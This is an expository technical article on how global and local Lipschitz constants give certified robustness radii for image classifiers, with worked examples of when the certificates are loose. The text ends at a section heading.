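# Local and global Lipschitz constants in certified robustness

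## How a Lipschitz constant gives a robustness guarantee

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to the input that gives a different class the highest score. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that changes too slight for a person to notice can make accurate deep networks misclassify images, and they named the altered inputs adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced two classifiers' accuracy to zero. Much larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, made the digits hard to read but still left 51% of them correctly classified.

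Certified robustness means trying to prove, for a given input, that no perturbation below a stated size can change the prediction. One way to do this is to bound how fast the network's scores can change as the input moves. This bound is called a Lipschitz constant. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks built around this idea, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write that this guarantee takes the least computation of any currently known, because a single ordinary run of the network is enough once the constant is available.

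### Margin and boundary

Write $x$ for the input and $F_1(x), \dots, F_K(x)$ for the scores of the $K$ classes, and let $c$ be the class that wins at $x$. The margin is the lead of the winner over its closest rival:

$$M(x) = F_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} F_j(x).$$

With scores of 7.1 for cat, 4.3 for dog and 1.0 for truck, the margin is 2.8. If $c$ stays fixed while the input changes, the margin falls to zero where another class's score equals that of $c$, and these points form the decision boundary. The boundary distance of $x$ is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Length means the Euclidean or $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, unless another norm is named. Many networks end in a softmax step that turns scores into probabilities. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) point out in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that the analysis can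 stop just before that step, because softmax doesn't change the order of the classes.

Ideally, one would compute the boundary distance exactly, but this is usually infeasible for a deep network. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, note that finding the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision is typically a non-convex problem and therefore intractable. Robustness guarantees instead use a certified radius, which is a proven lower bound on the boundary distance.

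### Slopes, gradients and constants

A margin is a difference of scores and a radius is a distance between inputs. What connects them is a rate of change.

The directional slope at $x$ along a unit vector $u$ is the change in the margin per unit of distance moved in that direction. It equals the inner product $\nabla M(x) \cdot u$, where the gradient $\nabla M(x)$ is the vector of partial derivatives, with one entry per pixel. The slope is greatest when $u$ points along the gradient, where it equals the gradient's length, and it is zero in every direction perpendicular to the gradient.

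For example, let $M(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$. The gradient is $(3, 4)$ everywhere and has length 5. The slope is 3 along the first axis, 4 along the second, 5 along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and 0 along $(0.8, -0.6)$. This dependence on direction is called anisotropy.

The counterpart of the gradient for all $K$ scores together is the Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the scores. A tiny perturbation $\delta$ changes the score vector by roughly $J(x)\delta$. $J(x)$ maps the set of perturbations of length at most 1 to an ellipsoid whose half-axis lengths are the singular values of $J(x)$. The largest singular value is therefore the greatest factor by which the network can stretch a tiny perturbation at $x$.

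All of that describes a single point, and a Lipschitz constant covers a region. It is a number $L$ with

$$|M(y) - M(z)| \le L\,\|y - z\|_2 \quad \text{for all } y, z \text{ in the region.}$$

The global constant is the smallest such $L$ for the whole input domain. The local constant is the smallest one for a stated ball around one input. Since the ball is part of the domain, the local constant is never larger than the global one. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) observe in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that one has to compute a local constant for every new input, whereas one computes a global constant only once, after which certification takes almost no extra computation. For real networks, one seldom knows either constant exactly, so one computes a provable upper bound instead. An overestimate of $L$ shrinks the certified radius but leaves the proof valid.

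On a convex domain, the $\ell_2$ constant of a differentiable function equals its largest gradient length. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) starts from this textbook fact. Convexity keeps the straight line from $y$ to $z$ inside the domain. The slope of $M$ along that line never exceeds the largest gradient length, so the total change in $M$ is at most that length times the distance from $y$ to $z$. No smaller constant works, because a short step along the gradient at the steepest point changes $M$ at almost exactly that rate. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, have kinks where no gradient exists, but the formula still applies because it holds for functions with piecewise continuous gradients.

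When perturbations are measured in another norm, the gradient is measured in the dual norm. Hölder's inequality gives $|\nabla M \cdot \delta| \le \|\nabla M\|_q \|\delta\|_p$ whenever $1/p + 1/q = 1$, so the constant for $\ell_p$ perturbations is the largest $q$-norm of the gradient. The most common case is $\ell_\infty$, where every pixel may change by up to some $\varepsilon$. Its dual is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute entries. In the toy case that is $3 + 4 = 7$ instead of 5, because both inputs can change by the full amount at once. With 3,072 inputs, the size of a small colour image, the $\ell_1$ norm of a gradient can be up to 55 times its $\ell_2$ norm, so a Lipschitz constant means little unless its norm is stated.

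### The certificate

Take two classes first. Let $M = F_1 - F_2$ be positive at $x$, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of $M$. For any perturbation $\delta$,

$$M(x + \delta) \ge M(x) - L\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

and the right-hand side stays positive as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < M(x)/L$. Class 1 therefore keeps winning, and the certified radius is $M(x)/L$. That is the whole proof.

In the toy case, the margin at the point $(3, 1)$ is 8 and the constant is 5, so the certified radius is $8/5 = 1.6$. The point $(2.04, -0.28)$ lies at exactly that distance and has margin zero, so no larger radius can be certified here. Hein and Andriushchenko show that this holds for linear classifiers in general. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the radius is $8/7$, or about 1.14 per coordinate.

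With more than two classes, let $L$ be the constant of the whole score vector, so that $\|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|_2 \le L\|\delta\|_2$. Pick any rival $j$. Suppose the perturbation changes the winning score by $a$ and the rival's score by $b$. These are two entries of the score change, so $a^2 + b^2 \le L^2\|\delta\|_2^2$. The winner's lead over the rival changes by $a - b$, and

$$|a - b| \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

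The highest class score at $x$ exceeds every other score by at least $M(x)$, so that class stays highest while $\|\delta\|_2 < M(x)/(\sqrt{2}L)$. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this $\ell_2$ version. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) extends it to other $\ell_p$ norms by replacing $\sqrt{2}$ with $2^{1-1/p}$, which rises from 1 for $\ell_1$ to 2 for $\ell_\infty$.

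The $\sqrt{2}$ covers the worst case, in which the winning score falls and the rival score rises by equal amounts. This happens when the toy classifier has scores $M/2$ and $-M/2$. The vector's constant is then $5/\sqrt{2}$, which gives a radius of 1.6 again. If the scores are instead $M$ and 0, the predictions, margin and boundary stay the same, but the vector's constant rises to 5 and the radius drops to 1.13. Bounding the difference $F_c - F_j$ directly for each rival is better when the computation is feasible. Hein and Andriushchenko build their guarantee on those differences, and Tsuzuku and colleagues offer a variant that uses the differences between the last layer's weight vectors. Leino and colleagues give a simple version that adds the constants of the two scores and a tighter one that bounds the difference itself.

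A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. Multiplying every score by ten makes both the margin and $L$ ten times larger, but the boundary stays where it was. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one small photograph for two networks. For an ordinary 56-layer residual network, the margin is 10.2 at the photograph and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of nearly 150. The other network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its construction keeps the global constant at or below 1. Its certified radius is about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. This margin is thirty times smaller, but the guaranteed distance is more than three times the distance at which the ordinary network fails.

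### Robust, certified, correct, or merely unbroken

A classifier is robust at $x$ for a radius $\varepsilon$ if no perturbation of length up to $\varepsilon$ changes its prediction. It can be robust there even if no one can prove it. No useful classifier is robust everywhere, because some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to the decision boundary.

A prediction is certified at $\varepsilon$ when a computation has proved that it is robust at that radius. Brau and colleagues stress that a classifier can have either robustness or provability without the other. Heavy data augmentation may produce a network that is hard to fool but whose robustness nobody has proved. The robustness of a linear classifier with small margins can be proved exactly, but it holds only within a tiny radius.

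A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball, whether or not it is correct. If a network confidently classifies an image of a cat as a truck, a large certificate guarantees that it classifies every image in a large ball around it as a truck too.

An attack is an algorithm that searches for a perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. If it finds one of length 0.5, the input's distance to the decision boundary is at most 0.5. If it finds none, such a perturbation may still exist, and many defences that withstood the known attacks later failed against stronger or better-tuned ones.

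For a single input, the certified radius is at most the distance to the decision boundary, and any successful perturbation is at least that long. Over a test set, robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and robustly, and certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a certificate at $\varepsilon$. Every certified input is robust, so certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack cannot fall below robust accuracy, because every robust input survives every attack of size at most $\varepsilon$.

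The lower and upper bounds on an image's distance to the decision boundary can be far apart. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer residual network on photographs of house numbers and could certify a radius above 0.029 for more than half of the test images. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard search for small perturbations, accuracy was 55.11% at size 0.5 and 17.69% at 1.0. If misclassified images count as having distance zero, the median distance to the boundary is between 0.029 and 1.0, and these bounds differ by a factor of more than thirty.

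The lower end of the bracket also depends on a sound certifier. The power method, a common way to find a layer's largest singular value, approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early gives an $L$ that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in a published certifier. In one of their demonstrations, it certified 98.42% of the handwritten-digit test set as robust at radius 1.58, although there were many adversarial examples within that radius.

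### Early history

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" and, in the same paper, linked them to Lipschitz constants. They treated a network as a chain of layers, bounded how much each layer can amplify a perturbation, and noted that the product of these bounds is a bound for the whole network. For the image network AlexNet, the eight layer bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product was about 790,000. With that constant, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of roughly nine millionths. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not show that such examples exist. They suggested penalising the layer bounds during training. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) observed that the constant can grow exponentially with depth, and used a penalty to keep each layer's weight matrix close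 to orthogonal, which keeps the layer's constant near 1.

Hein and Andriushchenko instead bounded the gradient only inside a ball around the input. They describe their guarantee as the first formal one specific to an individual input. The radius it gives cannot exceed the ball's, because the gradient bound holds only inside the ball. They derived the guarantee for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, where their local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

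Tsuzuku and colleagues went back to the global constant and changed the training instead. Their procedure adds $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon L$ to every score except that of the true class before computing the loss, so that the network has to earn a margin large enough for a certificate at $\varepsilon$. On a small network, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 with ordinary training to 1.02. They also set out the order of the quantities involved:

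$$\frac{M}{\text{computed bound}} \;\le\; \frac{M}{\text{global constant}} \;\le\; \frac{M}{\text{local constant}} \;\le\; \text{boundary distance},$$

where all the constants refer to the margin and the local ball is wide enough to reach the boundary. The looseness ratio, boundary distance divided by certified radius, measures the gap between the two ends, and a value of 1 means that the certificate is exact. For the ordinarily trained network, an attack called DeepFool found perturbations with a median length of 0.97. Set against the certified median of 0.012, that puts the typical looseness ratio at up to about 80.

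## When the guarantee matches the true distance and when it falls short

The ordinarily trained network of Tsuzuku and colleagues has a looseness ratio of 80, and a ratio that large can have different causes. The computed bound may greatly overestimate the true Lipschitz constant. The bound may be accurate but reflect a steep region far from the input. Or the score may be steep right beside the input, but in directions that don't lead to the boundary. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how fast the margin actually falls between the input and the boundary.

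### The margin as a sum of slopes

Take two classes and a margin $M = F_1 - F_2$ that is positive at $x$. Let $x^*$ be the closest point of the decision boundary, $D$ its distance from $x$, and $u$ the unit vector pointing from $x$ to $x^*$. Now walk from $x$ to $x^*$ in a straight line. The margin starts at $M(x)$ and ends at zero, and at every step it changes at the rate given by the directional slope along $u$. Adding up the steps gives

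$$M(x) = \int_0^D -\nabla M(x+tu)\cdot u \; dt,$$

where the minus sign turns the slope into a downward slope. Dividing by $D$ gives $M(x)/D = \bar s$, the average downward slope on the shortest path to the boundary.

The certificate divides the same margin by a computed bound $K$. The looseness ratio, boundary distance over certified radius, is therefore $D/(M/K) = K/\bar s$. Inserting the global constant $L_{\text{glob}}$ and the local constant $L_{\text{loc}}$ splits it into three ratios:

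$$\frac{D}{M/K} \;=\; \frac{K}{L_{\text{glob}}} \times \frac{L_{\text{glob}}}{L_{\text{loc}}} \times \frac{L_{\text{loc}}}{\bar s}.$$

Here $L_{\text{loc}}$ is the local Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius $D$ around $x$, the smallest ball centered at $x$ that contains the path. Every ratio is at least 1 because of the ordering that Tsuzuku and colleagues set out.

The ratio $K/L_{\text{glob}}$ depends only on how tight the computed bound $K$ is. It is 1 when the bound is exact, as for a linear score whose constant we can read off the weights. The ratio $L_{\text{glob}}/L_{\text{loc}}$ is 1 when the score is as steep somewhere in the ball as it is anywhere in the domain.

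It is much harder for $L_{\text{loc}}/\bar s$ to equal 1. The downward slope at a point of the path is the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between the path and the direction of steepest descent. For the average slope to reach $L_{\text{loc}}$, the gradient must have length $L_{\text{loc}}$ at practically every point of the path and point straight back along it. The ratio therefore exceeds 1 if the score is flatter on the path than at its steepest place nearby, or if it is steepest in some other direction. The angle can be almost anything until the path ends at $x^*$, where it is zero if the boundary is smooth and the gradient isn't zero, because the gradient and the shortest path are then both perpendicular to the boundary.

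For a real network, $D$ is unknown, and so is $\bar s$. An attack that succeeds at length $A$ shows only that $\bar s \ge M/A$, so the figure of 80 means that the computed bound was at most about 80 times the average slope for a typical test image. It doesn't show how much each of the three ratios contributes to the 80.

With more than two classes, the same analysis applies to each rival class separately. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018), a method for bounding a network's Jacobian over a region, certifies the smallest of the quotients $(F_c - F_j)/L_j$, where $L_j$ is a Lipschitz constant of $F_c - F_j$ in a ball around the input. This can add a little slack, because the rival with the smallest quotient need not be the one whose boundary is nearest.

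### Scores that equal the distance

All three ratios would be 1 if the size of the score at each input were the distance to the boundary. The signed distance function of a binary classifier has this property, and its sign gives the class. It has the same predictions and boundary as the original score.

*The Price of Robustness* (2026), a paper on why stable classifiers need many parameters, gives a short proof that the global constant of this function is 1. Take two inputs $y$ and $z$. If they belong to the same class, one way to get from $y$ to the other class is to go through $z$, so the boundary distance at $y$ is at most $\|y-z\|_2$ plus the boundary distance at $z$. The same holds with $y$ and $z$ swapped, so the two distances differ by at most $\|y-z\|_2$. If $y$ and $z$ belong to different classes, the straight line between them crosses the boundary. The part of the line on each input's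 side is at least as long as that input's boundary distance, so the sum of the two distances, which equals the change in the signed score, is at most $\|y-z\|_2$.

The lemma in *The Price of Robustness* covers any bounded, path-connected domain. This is slightly too broad, because the argument for two points in different classes works only if the straight line between them stays inside the domain. Suppose the domain is a horseshoe whose two arms belong to different classes. Two points directly across a gap of width 1 then have signed distances of 1 and $-1$, a change of 2 over a distance of 1. This hardly matters for images, because images with pixel values between 0 and 1 form a cube, which is convex.

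With a constant of 1 and a margin of $D$, the certificate is $D/1$, which is exact. A step of length $t$ from $x$ towards its nearest boundary point $x^*$ shortens the distance to the boundary by exactly $t$, because if the new point were less than $D - t$ from the boundary, $x$ would be less than $D$ from it. The slope is therefore 1 along the whole path, and it can't be more than 1 anywhere. The gradient has length 1 wherever the nearest boundary point is unique. At the centre of a circle, every boundary point is equally near and the function has a kink, but such points take up no volume, so the function is said to have "gradient norm 1 almost everywhere".

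Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, note that the gradient of the signed distance $d$ also gives the closest adversarial example in a single step, $x^* = x - d(x)\nabla d(x)$. An attacker can use the same formula. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, don't consider this a weakness, and it doesn't seem to be one, since the certificate already gives the distance to that example.

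Béthune and colleagues prove that any binary classifier whose two classes are closed sets has a 1-Lipschitz score with gradient norm 1 almost everywhere. The boundary can be arbitrarily jagged, because the constraint limits the score's steepness but not the shape of its zero set. This result is stronger than their remark that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant produces a 1-Lipschitz network with the same predictions, because such rescaling does not change the certified radius.

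Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, proves a version for many classes, in which every boundary that some Lipschitz score can produce also has a score for which the certificate is exact. One construction sets the winning class's score to the input's distance from the boundary and every other score to zero. The difference between any two scores then has a Lipschitz constant of 1, by the same argument as for two classes, and the margin equals $D$. Brau and colleagues define their signed distance classifiers more strictly, requiring every difference $F_i - F_j$ to be the signed distance to the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$. This restricts the boundary as well as the score. With three linear scores in the plane, for example, the three boundaries must meet at 120 degrees.

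Leino's theorem is an existence result. He points out that no polynomial-time certifier can be exact on every network unless P = NP. The theorem avoids this limit by letting the learner choose the score, which shifts the difficulty to training. Networks trained towards signed distance have so far only approximated it.

### Corners

A score whose gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere is not necessarily a signed distance. For example, $M(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ is negative only where both coordinates are negative. Its gradient is $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ everywhere off the diagonal, so the gradient norm there and the global Lipschitz constant are both 1. At the point $(1, 0.9)$, the margin and the certified radius are also 1, but the nearest boundary point is the corner at the origin, at a distance of 1.35. The shortest path runs diagonally while the gradient points along the first axis, so the average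 slope along the path is only 0.74.

Brau and colleagues prove that unit gradients suffice near the boundary if the score is smooth on an open set containing the whole boundary. The corner violates that condition. They also recall that any function that is smooth and has unit gradients on the whole space must be affine, meaning linear plus a constant. Every signed distance function with a curved boundary therefore has kinks somewhere, but the result still applies if they lie outside the open set. For $\|x\|_2 - 1$, the signed distance to a circle of radius 1, the only kink is at the centre.

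Leino shows that corners are a general problem for networks with ReLU units, which are piecewise linear. The inputs that a global constant only just certifies at radius $\varepsilon$ all have the same margin, so they form a level set of the score, which in these networks consists of flat pieces. But the inputs whose distance to the boundary is exactly $\varepsilon$ form an arc around a corner, which flat pieces can't match even if the constant is computed perfectly.

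His thought experiment measures the loss in $d$ dimensions, at a corner where $d$ perpendicular faces meet. He considers the cube of width $\varepsilon$ that touches the corner on the outside. If the level sets run parallel to the faces, the certificate covers none of this cube, although only the points within $\varepsilon$ of the corner fail to be robust at $\varepsilon$. By his formula, those points fill 79% of the cube in two dimensions, 52% in three, and 0.25% in ten. The farthest point of the cube is $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ from the boundary and still gets no certificate at $\varepsilon$. A network can approximate the arc with many small flat pieces, but this uses capacity without improving its predictions.

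### One sensitive direction among thousands

The loss in the corner example came from a mismatch of directions, but strong dependence on direction doesn't always loosen the certificate. In $d$ dimensions, the linear score $w\cdot x + b$ changes along only one direction, so it is as anisotropic as a score can be. Its certificate is still exact, as it was for $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, because $K$, both constants and the average slope all equal $\|w\|_2$.

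Anisotropy does change the distance to the boundary in other directions. Along a unit vector $v$, searching both ways, the linear score reaches its boundary at distance $D\|w\|_2/|w\cdot v|$. For a random $v$, the squares of its $d$ components add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, including the square of the component along $w$. The typical slope along $v$ is therefore about $\|w\|_2/\sqrt d$, and the typical distance is about $\sqrt d$ times $D$. For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs, $\sqrt d$ is about 55. If the component along $w$ is treated as Gaussian, which is very accurate at this size, the distance to the boundary exceeds $82D$ along half of all random lines and $28D$ along 95% of them.

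Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove the general version. For affine classifiers, the smallest perturbation within a random $m$-dimensional subspace that changes the prediction is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the boundary distance $D$. With $m = 1$ the subspace is the random line again, and the theorem's bounds are loose. For two classes, the distance along the line lies between $0.31\sqrt d\,D$ and $33\sqrt d\,D$ with at least 70% probability. From about $m = 250$ the constants are close to 1. An attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. The paper extends the result to curved boundaries, provided that the curvature is small compared with $m/(dD)$.

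Two papers find that a linear classifier's robustness to random noise exceeds its adversarial distance by a factor that scales as $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) constructs an example in which the adversarial distance stays at 0.1 as $d$ grows. At $d = 2500$, where $\sqrt d$ is 50, the robustness to uniform random noise is at least 15 times the adversarial distance. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) finds the factor $\sqrt d$ for both uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise, provided the classifier's weight vector is random.

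A network's tolerance of random noise fifty times as long as its certified radius is not evidence that the certificate is loose, because a linear classifier with an exact certificate can tolerate the same noise. Showing that a certificate is loose requires the length of the shortest path to the decision boundary, and the next three examples are small enough that we can compute it.

### Scores that rise and fall together

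Let the inputs be points $(x, y)$ in the plane, and let the two scores be

$$F_1 = 100y + x, \qquad F_2 = 100y - x.$$

The margin is $2x$ and the boundary is the line $x = 0$. At any point with $x = 1$, the margin is 2 and the distance to the boundary is 1.

The certificate that uses the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the whole score vector gives a radius of $M/(\sqrt2 L)$. The Jacobian has rows $(1, 100)$ and $(-1, 100)$, and its singular values are $\sqrt2$ in the $x$ direction and $100\sqrt2$ in the $y$ direction. So $L$ is $100\sqrt2$, about 141, which makes $\sqrt2 L = 200$ and the certified radius $2/200 = 0.01$. Adding the constants of the two scores, as the simple version from Leino and colleagues does, gives almost the same radius, because each constant is just above 100. The margin's own constant is 2, which gives a radius of $2/2 = 1$, the true distance.

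The looseness ratio of the vector certificate is 100. All of it comes from the ratio of the computed bound to the global constant, because the certificate uses 200 as a valid upper bound on the margin's constant of 2. The other two ratios are 1. The bound is loose because the score vector is extremely sensitive to $y$, but $y$ moves both scores by the same amount and the prediction depends only on their difference.

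The same thing happens whenever a network adds a single function of the input to every score. The predictions and the margin don't change, but the Lipschitz constant of the score vector can grow without limit. The shift doesn't change the softmax probabilities either, so ordinary training on them doesn't directly penalize it.

Bounding the difference between each pair of scores avoids this kind of loss. For networks that end in a linear layer on top of a 1-Lipschitz part, *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) proves that the difference between two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\|W_l - W_i\|_2$, where $W_l$ and $W_i$ are the corresponding rows of last-layer weights. Anything the last layer adds to both scores cancels when they are subtracted. In the example, the rows $(1,100)$ and $(-1,100)$ differ by $(2,0)$, which has length 2, so the certificate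 is exact again.

### Fast ripples

In the next example the constant of the margin is exactly right, and the certificate still falls far short. Let the margin be

$$f(x, y) = x + 0.05\,\sin(100y),$$

and take the point $(1, 0)$, where $f = 1$. The gradient is $(1,\; 5\cos(100y))$. Its greatest length is $\sqrt{26}$, or 5.10, so the certified radius is $1/5.10$, about 0.20.

The boundary is a wavy line that stays within 0.05 of $x = 0$. Its closest point to $(1, 0)$ is very near the crest at $(0.05, -0.016)$, at a distance of 0.95. The looseness ratio is about 4.8.

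A local constant doesn't help. At $(1, 0)$ the cosine is 1 and the gradient is $(1, 5)$. The slope is therefore greatest at the centre of the ball, and every ball around the point has the constant 5.10. The average slope on the shortest path is $1/0.95$, or 1.05, so all of the looseness comes from the ratio of the local constant to the average slope. The gradient's norm at the start of the path is nearly five times that average, but the path makes an angle of about 78 degrees with the direction of steepest descent.

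The score can't keep falling at its steepest rate. If it did, a step of 0.196 along the direction of steepest descent would bring the margin to zero. The ripple actually rises and falls three times during that step, and the margin at the end is still about 0.94. The Lipschitz constant measures the ripple's steepness but not its height. With $\sin(1000y)$ in place of $\sin(100y)$, the constant rises to 50 and the certified radius drops to 0.02, while the boundary distance remains about 0.95. Using the height gives a much better guarantee, because the ripple never lowers the margin by more than 0.05 and the prediction is therefore safe as long as $x$ changes by less than 0.95. This argument recovers practically the whole distance without using the slope in the $y$ direction.

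Here, dependence on direction does loosen the radius. The score is steep along $y$ and moderate along $x$. The path to the decision boundary runs along $x$, but the certificate uses the steepest rate of change for every direction. Unlike with the linear score, moving in the steepest direction does not lead to the boundary.

### A stretched boundary

Ripples leave a local constant powerless. In smoother scores it can recover much of the loss, and how much depends on how one uses it. Let

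$$f(x, y) = 1 - x^2 - \frac{y^2}{100},$$

which is positive inside an ellipse that reaches 1 from the centre along $x$ and 10 along $y$. Take the point $(0, 9)$ near the upper tip, where $f = 0.19$.

The gradient is $(-2x, -y/50)$. Inside the ellipse its length is greatest at $(\pm1, 0)$, where it equals 2. The score is steeper outside the ellipse, but a perturbation has to reach the boundary before leaving, so the Lipschitz constant inside the ellipse is enough. The certified radius is $0.19/2 = 0.095$.

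Minimising $x^2 + (y-9)^2$ along the ellipse gives a true distance of $\sqrt{2/11}$, or about 0.43, at $y = 100/11$ (about 9.09) and $x = \pm0.42$. The sides of the ellipse are much closer than the tip, which is 1 away, straight up. The looseness ratio is 4.5.

With a circular boundary, the score $1 - x^2 - y^2$ at $(0, 0.9)$ has the same margin of 0.19 and the same constant of 2, so its certified radius is also 0.095. The distance to the boundary is 0.1, so the looseness ratio is only 1.05. Stretching the circle tenfold in one direction changes only its anisotropy, but it multiplies the ratio by more than four.

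In the ball of radius 0.43 around $(0, 9)$ the local constant is 0.87, and the average slope on the shortest path is $0.19/0.43$, or 0.45. The accounting is therefore

$$4.5 \approx 1 \times \frac{2}{0.87} \times \frac{0.87}{0.45} \approx 1 \times 2.3 \times 2.0.$$

The steepest part of the ellipse is nine units away and irrelevant to this input, but it still shrinks the guarantee by a factor of 2.3. The other factor, about 2, arises because the slope along the path rises from 0.04 at the start, where the path is almost at right angles to the gradient, to 0.85 at the boundary.

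Someone certifying with a local constant has to choose the ball without knowing the boundary distance. Within distance $t$ of the point, the steepest slope is very nearly $\sqrt{4t^2 + 0.18^2}$, so the constant grows with the ball. A small ball limits the guarantee because it ends at the ball's edge, while enlarging the ball eventually reduces the certified radius. With a ball of radius 0.43, the certified radius is only $0.19/0.87 = 0.22$. The best choice is the ball whose radius equals 0.19 divided by its constant, which here has radius 0.30 and constant 0.63.

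That certificate still charges the price of the ball's outer edge for the whole way. Zhang and colleagues remove this waste. A perturbation that has travelled a distance $t$ is still inside the ball of radius $t$, so its slope at that moment is at most the constant $L(t)$ of the smaller ball. The total fall in the margin over a distance $R$ is therefore at most

$$\int_0^R L(t)\,dt \;\le\; R\,L(R),$$

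and the prediction is safe as long as the integral stays below the margin. In the example this gives 0.41. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues approximate the integral from above with 30 intervals, using the larger constant for each interval. The same procedure on the ellipse gives 0.405, so the guarantee survives the approximation almost undiminished.

| Method at $(0, 9)$ | Radius | Share of the true distance |
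|---|---|---|
| Global constant | 0.095 | 22% |
| Local constant, best ball | 0.30 | 71% |
| Local constants integrated outward | 0.41 | 96% |
| True boundary distance | 0.43 | 100% |
| Gradient at the point, extrapolated | 1.06 | unsafe |

The last row of the table shows an easy mistake, which is to divide the margin by the length of the gradient at $(0, 9)$. That length is 0.18, so the radius would be $0.19/0.18 = 1.06$, but a ball of that radius contains the tip of the ellipse and boundary points on both sides. The gradient points along $y$, where the boundary is far away, and doesn't reflect that the score bends a hundred times more sharply along $x$. A certificate needs an upper bound on the slope throughout the region it covers, and the slope at one point is only an estimate of how the margin will fall.

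Integrating $L(t)$ helped here because the score is flat near the input and steepens gradually. It does not help on the ripples, where $L(t)$ is 5.10 from the start, so the integral is 5.10 times the radius.

### The radius and the region it covers

At the centre of the same ellipse, the guarantee falls short in a different way. The margin and the boundary distance are both 1, with the nearest boundary along $x$. The global constant of 2 certifies a radius of 0.5. The local constant in a ball of radius $t$ around the centre is $2t$, so the best radius a single ball can certify is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. Integrating $2t$ outward to radius $R$ gives $R^2$, which reaches the margin of 1 at $R = 1$. This certificate is exact and its looseness ratio is 1, so no better bound can enlarge the ball.

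The ball nevertheless covers only a tenth of the region where the prediction stays the same, because its area is $\pi$ and the ellipse's is $10\pi$. A perturbation of length 9 along $y$ is safe, but no ball-shaped certificate can include it. The share becomes tiny in higher dimensions. A ten-dimensional ellipsoid with one half-axis of 1 and nine of 10 has a billion times the volume of the largest ball that fits inside it.

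A certificate can thus fall short in two ways. Its radius can be smaller than the distance to the boundary, which better bounds can fix. Or the radius can equal that distance, but the ball does not match the shape of the safe region. Anisotropy always causes this mismatch to some degree. The linear score is the most extreme case, because its safe region is an unbounded half-space and the ball touches the edge at a single point. Anisotropy can also make the radius too small, depending on whether the steep directions lead toward the boundary.

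Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) start from the second problem in *ANCER*. They train a classifier on a toy two-dimensional dataset whose classes differ by distance from the origin, then draw the best possible circle and ellipse around each of two inputs. Around one input, the ellipse is barely larger than the circle because the curve of the decision boundary leaves little room to extend it. Around the other, the ellipse is considerably larger because the nearest boundary point limits the circle's radius in every direction.

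To compare regions of different shapes, Eiras and colleagues call one certificate superior to another if its region strictly contains the other's. Often neither region contains the other, so they compare volumes instead. For an ellipsoid with half-axes $a_1, \dots, a_n$, they use the $n$th root of their product, which is the radius of a ball with the same volume. In the example, this radius is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, for the full ellipse and 1 for the disc.

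A larger certified volume does not always mean better protection, though. An ellipse around the centre with half-axes 0.5 and 10 lies entirely within the safe region and has five times the area of the exact disc, but it guarantees a radius of only 0.5 against an attacker who can choose any direction. Ellipsoidal guarantees are therefore most clearly an improvement when they contain the ball they replace. Otherwise they give less protection in the worst direction and more in others, and whether that is preferable depends on which perturbations one expects.

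## How sensitivity varies by direction in trained networks

In the worked examples, the formula for the score shows where it is steep and in which directions. For a trained network, researchers have to measure this, and they have measured three things. The length of the gradient at many inputs shows whether the network is steeper around some images than others. The slopes in many directions at a single input show how much the slope there depends on direction. The curvature of the decision boundary affects how far away the boundary is in directions other than that of its nearest point. One of these can be large while the others are small. A linear score, for example, has the same gradient everywhere and a flat boundary, but its slope depends on direction as strongly as any score's can.

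### One photograph in two directions

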